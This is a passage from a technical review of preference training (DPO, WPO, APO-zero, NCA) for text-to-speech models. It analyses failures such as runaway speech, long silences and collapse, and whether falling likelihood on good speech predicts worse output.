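Silence tokens tend to follow one another, so a small change in probability can make a pause much longer. If each silence token has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the average run is 10 tokens, or 0.4 seconds at 25 tokens a second. At 99 per cent, it is 100 tokens, or 4 seconds. No measurement in these studies shows preference training causing such a shift, so the link is inferred. However, overfitting to silence is a known risk in earlier training stages. *Voxtral TTS* reports giving frames without speech less weight in pretraining, and very long silences no weight, to avoid it.

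Stalling is a related fault in which the model holds a sound for too long. *AlignDPO* measures it with a stretch ratio, the share of speech sounds that last at least twice the mean duration in the voice sample. A forced aligner, a program that matches audio to a known text, marks where each sound begins and ends. If the mean is 80 milliseconds and 6 of 50 sounds last 160 milliseconds or more, the ratio is 0.12. *AlignDPO* used the ratio to help rank candidate readings but did not report it for the trained models, so it is unclear whether DPO reduced stalling.

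Runaway speech depends on the probability of the end token, and a large drop in that probability can barely change the average log-probability per token. If the end token's probability at the right moment falls from 0.9 to 0.09, its log-probability falls by 2.3 nats. Averaged over 250 tokens, that is less than 0.01 nats per token.

*GEPARD* (Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov, 2026) studies runaway speech in a TTS model that produces 21.5 frames a second, each with 32 small codes. A separate output, called the stop head, gives the probability of ending at each frame. Before preference training, the model worked well on long texts but often failed on texts of one or two words. The team generated eight short phrases, such as "Hello" and "Yes!", 50 times in each of four voices. Only 8.5 per cent of the 1,600 attempts were clean, and 36.7 per cent returned no audio within ten seconds. The median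 WER was 200 per cent because the model kept repeating the word.

Pavlov and colleagues tracked the stop head's output frame by frame in 80 runs to see whether it was at fault. It ended the audio correctly in 21 runs, ended it after 5 to 12 extra seconds in 28, and never ended it in 31. During the loops, the stop probability was below 0.01 on 99.67 per cent of frames and never between 0.1 and 0.5, so adjusting the stopping threshold would not have helped. Since the stop head often fired eventually, they concluded that the main network was failing to leave its speaking state.

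They also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many codes. Average entropy fell from 1.53 to 0.82 by frame 50 in clean runs, but only from 1.62 to 1.11 in failed runs. The team attributes the smaller drop to the input, in which eight tokens describing the voice outweighed one or two text tokens. Strengthening the text's influence during generation raised the success rate from 28.9 to 51.6 per cent, which supports that explanation. Uncertain speech tokens and runaway speech were therefore observed together, but the uncertainty came from short inputs, not from DPO.

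For preference training to correct the stop decision, that decision has to count in the likelihood. Pavlov and colleagues define the log-likelihood of a reading with $T$ frames as

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{c=1}^{32}\log p_c(y_t^{(c)})+\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\log(1-p_{\mathrm{stop},t})+\log p_{\mathrm{stop},T-1}$$

The first term covers the codes, the second covers every decision to continue, and the third covers the final decision to stop. The third term is omitted if the reading reached the length limit. Without the stop terms, the loss would not distinguish between two readings with the same codes, even if one had a 99 per cent chance of ending there and the other had almost none. The preference gradient would not reach the stop head, so stopping could change only through changes elsewhere in the network.

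Chosen readings are most useful for teaching the model to stop when they end where the current model would have carried on. Raising $\log p_{\mathrm{stop}}$ pushes the stop head's raw score up in proportion to $1-p_{\mathrm{stop}}$. The push is 0.996 if the model gives stopping a probability of 0.004 where the chosen reading ends, and close to zero if it is already almost certain to stop there. Lowering the likelihood of a runaway reading contributes little, because each decision to continue pushes the score up only in proportion to $p_{\mathrm{stop}}$. Over 200 frames with a stop probability of 0.0001, that adds up to 0.02.

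Models that use an end token need the same care. Vu and colleagues included the end token in the sequence likelihood, so DPO could directly change its probability, and the direction should depend on the pairs. If the rejected reading reached the length limit, it has no end token, so the loss contains only the chosen reading's end token and raises its probability. If the rejected reading stopped too early, DPO lowers the probability of its end token in that context. A dataset with mostly one kind of failure could therefore push the model towards the other, although no experiment here tests this.

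Pavlov and colleagues saw a related overcorrection. Unless their reward penalised readings that were too short as well as too long, preference training made the model stop at the first frame. They also divided each reading's log-ratio by its number of frames, which removes the advantage of lowering every token's probability when the rejected reading is longer.

With these measures, DPO worked well. In a harder test with one-word inputs and five difficult voices, three rounds of DPO raised the share of clean outputs from 26.8 to 67.1 per cent and cut runaway speech and timeouts from about 55 to about 5 per cent. An earlier attempt trained on only five voices, which tied the stop decision to those voices, and an unfamiliar voice still ran on in 46 per cent of cases. Training on 50 voices and hiding the voice description in 15 per cent of examples reduced the average failure rate for unfamiliar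 voices to 2.5 per cent.

### Noise and a changed voice

A speech decoder learns from the token sequences of real recordings. If preference training leads the model to produce token combinations that never occur in recordings, the decoder may turn them into clicks, buzzing or distortion. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

The risk should be greatest when a model samples several codes for each frame separately. Suppose two codes each take the value A or B and always match in real speech. If the model gives A a probability of 0.95 for both, separate sampling produces a mismatch in 9.5 per cent of frames. If training reduces that probability to 0.70, mismatches rise to 42 per cent. Residual codecs seem especially vulnerable because their later codes depend on the earlier ones. Pavlov and colleagues chose a codec whose 32 codes are independent by design to avoid this problem,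 but they ran no comparison on their own model to confirm that separate sampling is safe.

A changed voice should come from changes in the tokens that carry speaker detail. These are often in the later codebooks, where Liu and colleagues found the least consistent codes, so even before preference training the model may give the right code only slightly more probability than the alternatives. This could make these tokens easier to alter, but that is also an inference.

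Training only the token-generating network reduced speaker similarity in Vu and colleagues' collapsed run, from 0.739 to 0.496 on SEED-TTS Eval. The NISQA quality score also fell, from 4.17 to 3.46. The timbre may not have changed, though. CosyVoice's tokens are mainly phonetic, and badly garbled speech could lower the similarity score even if the voice were intact.

### Faults that preference training repairs

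All of these symptoms can appear without preference training, and some preference-training recipes reduce them. Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* reports that after DPO its model invented and skipped fewer words and was less prone to fade in volume during an utterance. WER fell from 4.08 to 0.83 per cent in German and from 5.01 to 3.22 per cent in French, while speaker similarity changed by no more than 0.01.

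The volume probably improved because Mistral's team ranked candidate readings by loudness consistency as well as by WER, speaker similarity and estimated quality, so the pairs contained direct information about fading. The team also trained cautiously, using a very low learning rate for only one epoch and combining DPO with the original training loss on high-quality speech. Longer training made the voice more robotic. The results therefore show what a cautious recipe can do, but they don't isolate the effect of the DPO loss.

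In *AlignDPO*, DPO without an alignment term also reduced word-level faults. Human listeners found them in 24 of 53 clips from the original model and 10 of 53 after DPO. A developer who hears skipped words after preference training should therefore generate the same texts in the same voices with the earlier checkpoint before attributing the skips to the training.

### Separating displacement from a bad reward or decoder

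The decoder is the easiest part to test. A developer can convert good recordings into tokens and straight back into sound. If the resulting audio is damaged, the codec or decoder has a fault that preference training did not cause. Vu and colleagues ran this test before training CosyVoice. The NISQA score for real recordings rose from 4.07 to 4.35, while the WER for synthetic recordings from another model, Qwen3-TTS, rose from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent. The decoder could evidently handle normal token sequences. It might still produce noise from unusual ones, so this test cannot show how it will behave after the model has drifted.

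A faulty reward can produce the same symptoms as displacement. *No Verifiable Reward For Prosody* used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt, so there was no fixed chosen response to displace. Its transcription-based reward cut the character error rate from 2.90 to 2.20 per cent but made the speech monotone, and listeners' preference rating fell from 1,150 to 754. Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised similarity scores, but it also produced very long outputs that often had no end token, and the character error rate reached 42.63 per cent.

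When the reward is faulty, the training score typically improves while the speech gets worse by some other measure. With displacement, the chosen responses lose likelihood, and new samples may get worse even on the measures used to choose the pairs. Both problems can occur together. A general fall in likelihood doesn't identify the cause, so it helps to track the tokens that match the symptom. For runaway speech, a developer can record the end token's probability at the true end of fixed recordings. For long pauses, they can record the probability that one silence token follows another.

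The audio needs several checks because each misses something.

| Symptom | Useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or looping words | WER split by error type; repeated phrases in the transcript | Poor delivery; mistakes by the recogniser |
| Long silence | Share of audio that a speech detector marks as silent | Whether a pause is natural |
| Stalling | Stretch ratio | Badly garbled speech, which is hard to align |
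| Runaway or early ending | Duration relative to text length; share reaching the length limit | Wrong words at normal length |
| Noise | NISQA's separate scores for noise, distortion and dropouts | Wrong words |
| Changed voice | Speaker similarity | Flat intonation |

Timeouts should count as failures, because leaving them out would hide the worst runaway cases. Results also depend on the test texts. Pavlov and colleagues' model had a WER of only 3.6 per cent on SEED-TTS Eval, which has almost no texts of one or two words. In their one-word tests with difficult voices, more than a third of outputs were still faulty after the second round of DPO. They released the second-round version because a third round made the model drift on unfamiliar material, including casual text, web addresses and emotional speech.

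People still need to listen to the audio. The detector in *AlignDPO* caught about 95 per cent of utterances with word-level faults, but only about half of the utterances it flagged had one. *Voxtral TTS* reports that UTMOS scores correlated only weakly with human preference. Listeners should hear a random sample as well as the flagged clips, because a monotone or robotic voice can pass every automatic check in the table.

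## Does a fall in likelihood predict worse speech?

A very large fall in the likelihood of good speech has accompanied acoustic collapse, but a moderate fall is a poor predictor of speech quality. The best evidence comes from Vu and colleagues, who scored the same speech before and after preference training and also tested the trained models' output. When likelihood fell moderately, word errors decreased in some runs and increased in others. Sometimes word errors increased even though good speech had become more likely.

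### Two models and two kinds of chosen speech

Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice-1 (300 million parameters) and GPT-SoVITS v4 on preference pairs. The chosen response in each pair was external speech, either from LibriTTS, a corpus of audiobook recordings, or from Qwen3-TTS, a larger speech model. The rejected response was the model's own reading. Each run made two passes through roughly 34,000 to 36,000 pairs. The study also tried a staged method that starts with partly external speech, but all the results below come from training directly on complete external responses.

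The team compared four losses. DPO and weighted preference optimization (WPO) reward only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and WPO gives more weight to pairs whose responses are probable under the current model. APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimization, and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) treat the two responses separately, so they directly reward making the chosen one more likely.

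The team measured likelihood on fixed probes for 1,000 utterances. Chosen-type probes were recordings or Qwen3-TTS readings, depending on which supplied the chosen responses in that run. Own-sample probes were readings the model had produced before training. The trained models read texts from LibriTTS and SEED-TTS Eval aloud, and Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed their speech. All the test utterances were in English and lasted four to ten seconds.

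### Collapse at a small beta

The table shows the eight runs that trained CosyVoice on recordings. Likelihood changes are in nats per token and WER is in per cent.

| Loss | Beta | Chosen-type probes | Own-sample probes | WER, LibriTTS | WER, SEED-TTS Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 0 | 3.87 | 4.27 |
| DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | −1.448 | 4.59 | 6.33 |
| DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | −22.301 | 29.78 | 63.02 |
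| WPO | 0.1 | −0.295 | −1.191 | 4.81 | 6.58 |
| WPO | 0.01 | −3.467 | −8.446 | 25.57 | 49.08 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | +0.083 | −0.516 | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | +0.056 | −9.243 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.420 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | −7.078 | 3.67 | 3.39 |

In this setting, the change in likelihood of the chosen-type probes perfectly separates good runs from bad ones. WER rose on both test sets in the four runs where these recordings became less likely on average, and fell on both in the four where they became more likely. The shifts were also nearly uniform across individual probes. None gained likelihood under DPO or WPO, while at least 96 per cent did under APO-zero and NCA.

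The two DPO runs differ widely when the averages are converted to probabilities. Before training, CosyVoice gave a typical token in a recording a probability of about 0.065. DPO reduced that to 0.046 with beta at 0.1 and to 0.002 with beta at 0.01. For a typical token in the model's own earlier readings, the probability fell from 0.081 to 0.019 at the larger beta and to about two in a hundred billion at the smaller. Guessing evenly among 4,096 codes would give each one a probability of 0.00024, so the model trained with the smaller beta had learned to avoid its former output rather than just become unsure about it.

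The two runs are easy to tell apart on the fixed probes, but their training losses would be nearly the same. The gap between the two kinds of probe grew by 1.1 nats per token with beta at 0.1 and by 18.8 with beta at 0.01. For a pair with 200 tokens in each response, the margins are 220 and about 3,770 nats. Multiplied by beta, they become 22 and 38, and either value puts the pair's loss below one billionth. Real pairs vary around these averages, and the model keeps learning from the harder ones, but both runs would still look successful from the loss.

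The own-sample probes are less informative because their likelihood fell in every run, including the four that reduced WER. With beta at 0.01, APO-zero lowered it by 9.243 nats per token and WPO by 8.446, yet LibriTTS WER was 3.77 per cent after APO-zero and 25.57 per cent after WPO. CosyVoice could therefore still produce clear speech after most of its former readings had become much less likely, presumably because it now produced other readings that were just as good.

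The identity from Rafailov and colleagues shows that some fall in likelihood on these probes is inevitable. The size of the fall estimates how far the model has moved from its former output, but doesn't show what the model now produces instead.

### The pattern breaks in other settings

For the remaining runs, the team kept beta at 0.1 and changed the chosen speech, the model or both.

| Model and chosen speech | Loss | Chosen-type probes | Own-sample probes | WER, LibriTTS | WER, SEED-TTS Eval |
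|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | Before training | 0 | 0 | 3.87 | 4.27 |
| | DPO | −0.318 | −1.400 | 3.27 | 2.60 |
| | WPO | −0.270 | −1.117 | 3.22 | 3.29 |
| | APO-zero | +0.152 | −0.562 | 3.32 | 2.65 |
| | NCA | +0.038 | −0.341 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | Before training | 0 | 0 | 9.50 | 4.27 |
| | DPO | −0.685 | −2.666 | 18.12 | 5.25 |
| | WPO | −0.030 | −0.504 | 13.03 | 4.58 |
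| | APO-zero | +0.138 | −0.414 | 11.78 | 3.83 |
| | NCA | +0.018 | −0.235 | 9.71 | 3.97 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | Before training | 0 | 0 | 9.50 | 4.27 |
| | DPO | −0.033 | −0.539 | 7.54 | 4.46 |
| | WPO | −0.027 | −0.520 | 7.59 | 4.77 |
| | APO-zero | +0.235 | −0.287 | 6.73 | 4.00 |
| | NCA | +0.014 | −0.208 | 7.20 | 4.52 |

The clearest counterexample is DPO on CosyVoice with Qwen3-TTS speech. Likelihood fell almost as much as in the run with recordings at the same beta, by 0.318 against 0.348 for the chosen-type probes and by 1.400 against 1.448 for the model's own samples. Fewer than 1 per cent of the chosen-type probes gained likelihood. Yet the model's speech became easier to understand, with WER falling from 3.87 to 3.27 per cent on LibriTTS and from 4.27 to 2.60 per cent on SEED-TTS Eval.

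The chosen speech may explain part of the difference. Whisper made fewer errors on the Qwen3-TTS readings than on the recordings (2.80 against 3.40 per cent), and the recordings lost most of their WER advantage over CosyVoice when the team converted them to CosyVoice's tokens. If the model shifts towards clearer speech in general, its output can improve without any particular example of clear speech becoming more likely.

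Speech can also get worse when likelihoods rise. Training GPT-SoVITS on recordings with APO-zero made 98.2 per cent of the chosen-type probes more likely, by an average of 0.138 nats per token. WER rose from 9.50 to 11.78 per cent on LibriTTS but fell from 4.27 to 3.83 per cent on SEED-TTS Eval. The likelihood change is a single number, so it could not have predicted both the rise and the fall.

Small average changes are particularly hard to interpret. WPO with recordings and DPO with Qwen3-TTS speech lowered GPT-SoVITS's chosen-type likelihood by almost the same amount, 0.030 and 0.033, but LibriTTS WER rose to 13.03 per cent with WPO and fell to 7.54 per cent with DPO. In both runs, about half of the probes gained likelihood and half lost it, so an average near zero doesn't mean little changed.

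If likelihood tracked quality, likelihood and WER would move in opposite directions. They did so in 14 of the twenty direct runs on LibriTTS and 17 on SEED-TTS Eval. On each test set, eight of these runs were of CosyVoice trained on recordings. In the other twelve runs, likelihood and WER moved in opposite directions six times on LibriTTS, no better than chance, and nine times on SEED-TTS Eval. The SEED-TTS Eval count needs some caution because the published tables give GPT-SoVITS and CosyVoice the same starting WER on that test set, 4.27 per cent, although their LibriTTS figures are far apart. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the signs of all eight GPT-SoVITS changes on SEED-TTS Eval are in doubt.

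With beta at 0.1, speaker similarity on LibriTTS fell by 0.016 to 0.025 in all four CosyVoice runs where likelihood fell on the chosen-type probes, and by at most 0.008 in the other four. The four runs with larger drops include the two where DPO and WPO improved WER. In those two runs, estimated sound quality also rose, from 4.48 to 4.54 on NISQA's five-point scale, so the speech became clearer and perhaps cleaner but slightly less like the target voice. When GPT-SoVITS was trained on Qwen3-TTS speech, similarity rose by about 0.1 with every loss function, whether likelihood rose or fell.

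### Reasons for caution about the comparison

In all twenty runs, DPO and WPO lowered the average likelihood of the chosen-type probes, while APO-zero and NCA raised it. The effect of the direction of change therefore can't be separated from the effect of the loss, and some other property of the losses could explain the differences in speech. Comparing values of beta doesn't isolate likelihood either, because a smaller beta also changes how far the whole model moves. A causal test would need to vary the likelihood of good speech while keeping the data, the loss on the pair and the model's overall movement as similar as possible.

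The data weighting also complicates the contrast between recordings and Qwen3-TTS speech. Vu and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by

$$w=4s(1-s),\qquad s=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\bar p(y^+)}{\bar p(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities before training. This weight is largest when the chosen response's typical token is half as probable as the rejected one's, and it is zero when the chosen response is at least as probable.

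CosyVoice assigned an average recording a slightly lower likelihood than its own reading, −2.73 against −2.51 nats per token, which gives a weight of about 0.63. It assigned an average Qwen3-TTS reading a higher likelihood than its own, −2.26 against −2.53, which gives a weight of zero. Many of the Qwen3-TTS pairs may therefore have had no influence, leaving training to rely on the minority in which the Qwen3-TTS reading was less likely than CosyVoice's own. The team compared weighting schemes and found no benefit from this formula. DPO reached a WER of 4.1 per cent with equal weights and 4.3 per cent with the formula. But those figures are far from the Qwen3-TTS run's 3.27 per cent, so the comparison probably used other data. It is unclear whether the improvement with Qwen3-TTS speech would remain under equal weighting.

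The WERs are also point estimates, and the study doesn't measure how much they would vary across repeated training runs. Elsewhere in the study, two checkpoints differed by 1.04 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.68 to 1.50 from resampling the test speakers. The rise in WER to 63 per cent is too large to be noise, but if the uncertainty is similar here, APO-zero's improvement from 3.87 to 3.77 per cent could easily be. The 0.6-point gain from DPO with Qwen3-TTS speech is more convincing, especially since the gain on the other test set was larger.

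No one listened to the speech either, and *No Verifiable Reward For Prosody* shows how much that can matter. In its blind test of Korean speech, 27 people compared pairs of clips and cast 596 votes, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The monotone version described earlier came last despite making the fewest errors. Another version, after two rounds of DPO, made more character errors than the starting model (3.60 against 2.90 per cent) but had a higher rating (1,190 against 1,150). On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point lead means winning only about 56 per cent of comparisons, so this isn't strong evidence that listeners preferred it. Still, it is a reason to be wary of treating a rise of less than a point in WER as proof of worse speech.

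Both models in the likelihood study only read text aloud, so we can't infer from these experiments what the same fall in likelihood would mean in a single-stream voice model.

### Why a falling average can be harmless

An average in nats gives a lot of weight to tokens that the model would rarely have sampled. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, its log-probability drops by 4.6 nats, but the output hardly changes because the model almost never sampled that token. If another token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is only 0.4 nats, yet the model now samples a different token 40 per cent of the time instead of 10.

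Im, Danieli and colleagues (*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, 2026) found that a small share of tokens accounted for most of the fall in likelihood in text models. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared each token's log-probability before and after training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats under DPO, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats.

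For the other two models, they counted the tokens whose log-likelihood had fallen by more than 2 nats. Multiplying the number of these outliers by their average fall gives their contribution to the total fall.

| Model after DPO | Average change per token | Outliers | Average change of outliers | Outliers' share of the net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.30 | 4.9% of tokens | −4.09 | 68% |
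| OLMo-7B-SFT | −0.16 | 1.8% of tokens | −5.90 | 68% |

Without the outliers, the average token would have lost only 0.10 nats in Mistral and 0.05 in OLMo. Im and colleagues argue that this is why answers can improve while their likelihood falls. DPO did improve the answers on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares them with GPT-4's. The length-corrected win rate rose from 18.2 to 23.7 per cent for Mistral and from 4.5 to 9.0 per cent for OLMo. But average scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 2.80 points for Mistral and 1.58 for OLMo, so DPO also made the models worse in ways the win rate didn't measure.

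They explain the outliers by saying that improbable tokens dominate the gradient, because the derivative of a log-probability has the probability in its denominator. This overstates the effect. In a softmax, the numerator shrinks along with the probability, so the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to $1-p$, which can't exceed 1. Improbable tokens do still matter more, since a token with a probability of 0.001 gets about ten times the gradient of one at 0.9. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a related pattern in Pythia-410M, a small text model, where the probability of already improbable outputs fell disproportionately.

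Im and colleagues also modified DPO to see whether limiting the displacement helps. Their version, N-DPO, divides each response's log-likelihood by its length and penalises changes in the two responses' combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the length-normalised probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rejected response loses probability, the chosen one has to gain some to keep the total steady.

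With Llama, the modification kept the chosen responses near their original likelihood, as intended. The win rate rose from 21.7 per cent under DPO to 25.0 per cent, and the average test score ended 3.04 points above the starting model instead of 3.25 below it. Scores also improved with Mistral and OLMo, but the average token lost more likelihood than under DPO, 0.48 nats against 0.30 in Mistral and 0.38 against 0.16 in OLMo. The N-DPO runs also used higher learning rates and different betas, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Whatever the cause, the runs with the larger average falls in likelihood gave the better results in two of the three models.

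Nobody has shown that speech tokens behave the same way, and Vu and colleagues report averages over whole sequences. CosyVoice's moderate falls of about 0.3 nats per token are similar in size to Mistral's, so a few outliers could account for much of them. The collapse is harder to explain this way. The largest fall for a single token in OLMo's DPO run was 57 nats. If no speech token fell further, the average change of −22.3 nats per token on the own-sample probes means at least 39 per cent of tokens lost likelihood.

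A concentrated fall in likelihood may still be harmful. Of the 1,016 outliers in OLMo, 37 were end-of-text tokens. A comparable fall for a speech model's end token could cause the model to keep generating speech after it should stop.

### Looking beyond the probe's own tokens

A fall in the likelihood of a fixed probe shows that its tokens lost probability, but not which tokens gained it. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested two measures that also take the alternative tokens into account. They trained text models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two other preference losses, and used a reward model to estimate how often the models' answers would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

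Higher likelihood for the chosen answers did not reliably produce a higher win rate. A curve fitted the relation with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Slightly lower likelihood tended to go with more varied answers and better performance on new prompts, while higher likelihood went with better recall of facts. Very large gaps in likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers could also reduce the win rate.

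Both measures use the ten most probable tokens at each position. The first is the total probability of those tokens. If it falls, the model is spreading probability over unlikely tokens, and sampling becomes more random. The second is the entropy of their probabilities. Shi and colleagues treat an initial rise in entropy as acceptable, because the favoured token may just be losing some of its lead. They treat a later drop in entropy as a warning that other tokens have become more probable than it.

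A case with three tokens shows why entropy can rise and then fall while the good token loses probability throughout:

| Stage | Good token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Lead disappears | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Another token takes over | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

These measures should suit speech models because they need only the probabilities that the model already computes, but the details would need testing. Ten tokens may be too few where many codes stand for almost the same sound, and a shift in probability to another code is harmless if it sounds the same. The normal level of entropy also changes within an utterance. In Pavlov and colleagues' clean runs, it fell by almost half over the first 50 frames, so a developer should compare the entropy at each position with its value at the same position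 before training.

### Likelihood as an alarm

A large fall in the likelihood of good speech is reason enough to stop a run and listen to its output. The likelihood of the chosen-type probes fell by more than 0.5 nats per token in three of the twenty direct runs. All three had more word errors on both test sets, and LibriTTS WER nearly doubled or rose even more in each. All three trained on recordings, and tokenizers differ, so 0.5 is not a general threshold.

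Smaller falls don't justify rejecting a model. In the seven runs where likelihood fell by 0.03 to 0.35 nats, LibriTTS WER improved in four and worsened in three. A rise doesn't justify accepting a model either, as the GPT-SoVITS results with APO-zero show. Likelihood is also a poor way to choose between healthy runs. Among the CosyVoice runs with recordings, APO-zero at a beta of 0.1 raised the chosen-type likelihood most, but NCA at 0.01 had the lowest WER on both test sets.

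A fall in likelihood would also be more useful as a warning if it came before speech got worse, but the direct-training results can't show whether it does. They compare the model only before training and at the end, so likelihood could have fallen well before the collapse or at the same time. To find out, researchers would need to score the probes and generate new speech at a series of checkpoints within one collapsing run. Scoring the probes takes less work because it requires no sampling, decoding or transcription. A developer can therefore score them often and generate speech less often, adding a listening check whenever the likelihood of good speech drops suddenly.

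## Does an added likelihood term on good speech prevent collapse?

In two speech studies, training with the preference loss alone severely damaged the model, and adding a likelihood term prevented the damage. In one, the character error rate of a token-based model tripled without the term and fell slightly with it. In the other, a model with continuous outputs could no longer produce intelligible speech when trained without it. The term made little difference where plain preference training was already stable.

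The added term is a supervised anchor, which trains the model on good speech with the usual likelihood loss during preference training. It protects the likelihood of that speech but doesn't directly protect the quality of the model's output, so the model can still get worse at things the preference pairs don't reward.

### When the anchor outweighs the downward push

The simplest anchor adds the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to the DPO loss:

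$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added likelihood term. In the earlier example, chosen log-likelihoods of −80, −100 and −120 all gave a DPO loss of 0.018 because the margin was always 40 nats. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the total losses become 0.818, 1.018 and 1.218, so training now favours the outcome where the chosen response is most likely.

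With $g^+$, $g^-$ and $c=\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ as before, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big[(c+\lambda)\,g^+-c\,g^-\big]$$

After a small step on one pair, the chosen log-likelihood falls only if

$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle>\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{c}\right)\|g^+\|^2$$

Under plain DPO, the factor in brackets is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $c$ starts at 0.05, so a $\lambda$ of 0.05 raises the factor to 2. When the margin reaches 40 nats, $c$ is 0.0018 and the same $\lambda$ raises the factor to about 29. The added likelihood term is therefore weakest, relative to the preference loss, at the start of training. A chosen response that loses likelihood early can regain it later.

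A large enough $\lambda$ rules out a fall for that step. The inner product can't exceed $\|g^+\|\,\|g^-\|$ and $c$ is always below beta, so it is sufficient that

$$\lambda\ge\beta\left(\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}-1\right)$$

If the rejected response's gradient is three times as long as the chosen one's, the likelihood term needs a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Rejected readings that run on for hundreds of extra tokens probably have longer gradients, so they may need a larger $\lambda$.

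This guarantee applies only to one small step on one pair. Steps on other pairs can still lower the chosen response's likelihood, as Kim and colleagues found for text. If the added likelihood term is computed on other speech, such as the original training recordings, it helps raise the chosen response's likelihood only where the gradients of the two likelihoods point in similar directions.

Two recipes with the same $\lambda$ can also differ greatly in the anchor's strength, because DPO uses the total log-likelihood over all tokens, while training code often averages the supervised loss per token. For a 250-token reading, a $\lambda$ of 0.05 on the average is equivalent to 0.0002 on the total. At the start of training, that would raise the factor from 1 to only 1.004, and the anchor's weight would not match the preference loss's until the margin reached about 62 nats.

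### Penalising a fall, or scoring each response separately

An ordinary anchor keeps raising the chosen likelihood even when it is already above its starting value. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues published in 2024, acts only when it falls below the reference. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the two responses' log-likelihoods relative to the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[r^+-r^--\lambda\max(0,-r^+)\right]\right)$$

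When $r^+$ is negative, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)r^+-r^-$, so each nat the chosen response loses counts $1+\lambda$ times. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5, the chosen response has lost 20 nats, and the rejected one has lost 60. The bracket is then −60 and the loss is 6.0, compared with 0.018 under plain DPO. But the chosen response's likelihood can still fall despite the penalty. If the rejected response had lost 160 nats instead, the bracket would be 40 and the loss would again be 0.018.

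With $u^+=\beta r^+$ and $u^-=\beta r^-$, Vu and colleagues give the two losses that score each response separately as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}zero}}=1-\sigma(u^+)+\sigma(u^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(u^+)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u^+)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u^-)$$

APO-zero's loss always falls as the chosen score rises. In NCA, the second term outweighs the first when the score gets too high, so the best chosen score is finite. Setting the derivative with respect to $u^+$ to zero gives $\sigma(-u^+)=\tfrac12\sigma(u^+)$, so $\sigma(u^+)=2/3$ and $u^+=\log 2$. This corresponds to a log-likelihood gain of 6.9 nats over the whole sequence when beta is 0.1, and 69 nats when beta is 0.01.

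The table compares the losses when the log-likelihood of the chosen response has fallen by 20 nats and that of the rejected response by 60, with beta at 0.1. The weights multiply $g^+$ and $g^-$ in the training step, and the table shows them divided by beta. The chosen likelihood falls further only if the inner product of $g^+$ and $g^-$ exceeds the ratio times $\|g^+\|^2$.

| Loss | Upward weight on chosen | Downward weight on rejected | Ratio |
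|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 5.99 | 1.00 | 6 |
| DPO with anchor, λ = 0.05 | 0.518 | 0.018 | 29 |
| APO-zero | 0.105 | 0.0025 | 43 |
| NCA | 0.821 | 0.0012 | 664 |

APO-zero and NCA have the same ratio as DPO at the first step, so they protect the chosen response only after the scores have moved. APO-zero's upward weight also fades if the chosen response's likelihood falls very far. After a drop of 80 nats, this weight would be 0.0003, whereas NCA's would be almost 1. Neither loss caused collapse in Vu and colleagues' runs, even with beta at 0.01.

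### Results with discrete speech tokens

In *MPO*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test on speech tokens. Their TTS model represents each time step with one code from a vocabulary of 8,192. They generated ten readings of each transcript in a 100-hour Mandarin corpus and selected preference pairs by character error rate. They then trained the model on these pairs with and without an added cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-likelihood of the correct tokens.

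| Model | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.72% |
| DPO alone, 5,000 steps | 4.57% |
| DPO alone, 10,000 steps | 6.41% |
| DPO alone, 15,000 steps | 14.52% |
| DPO with cross-entropy, nearly 20,000 steps | 4.24% |

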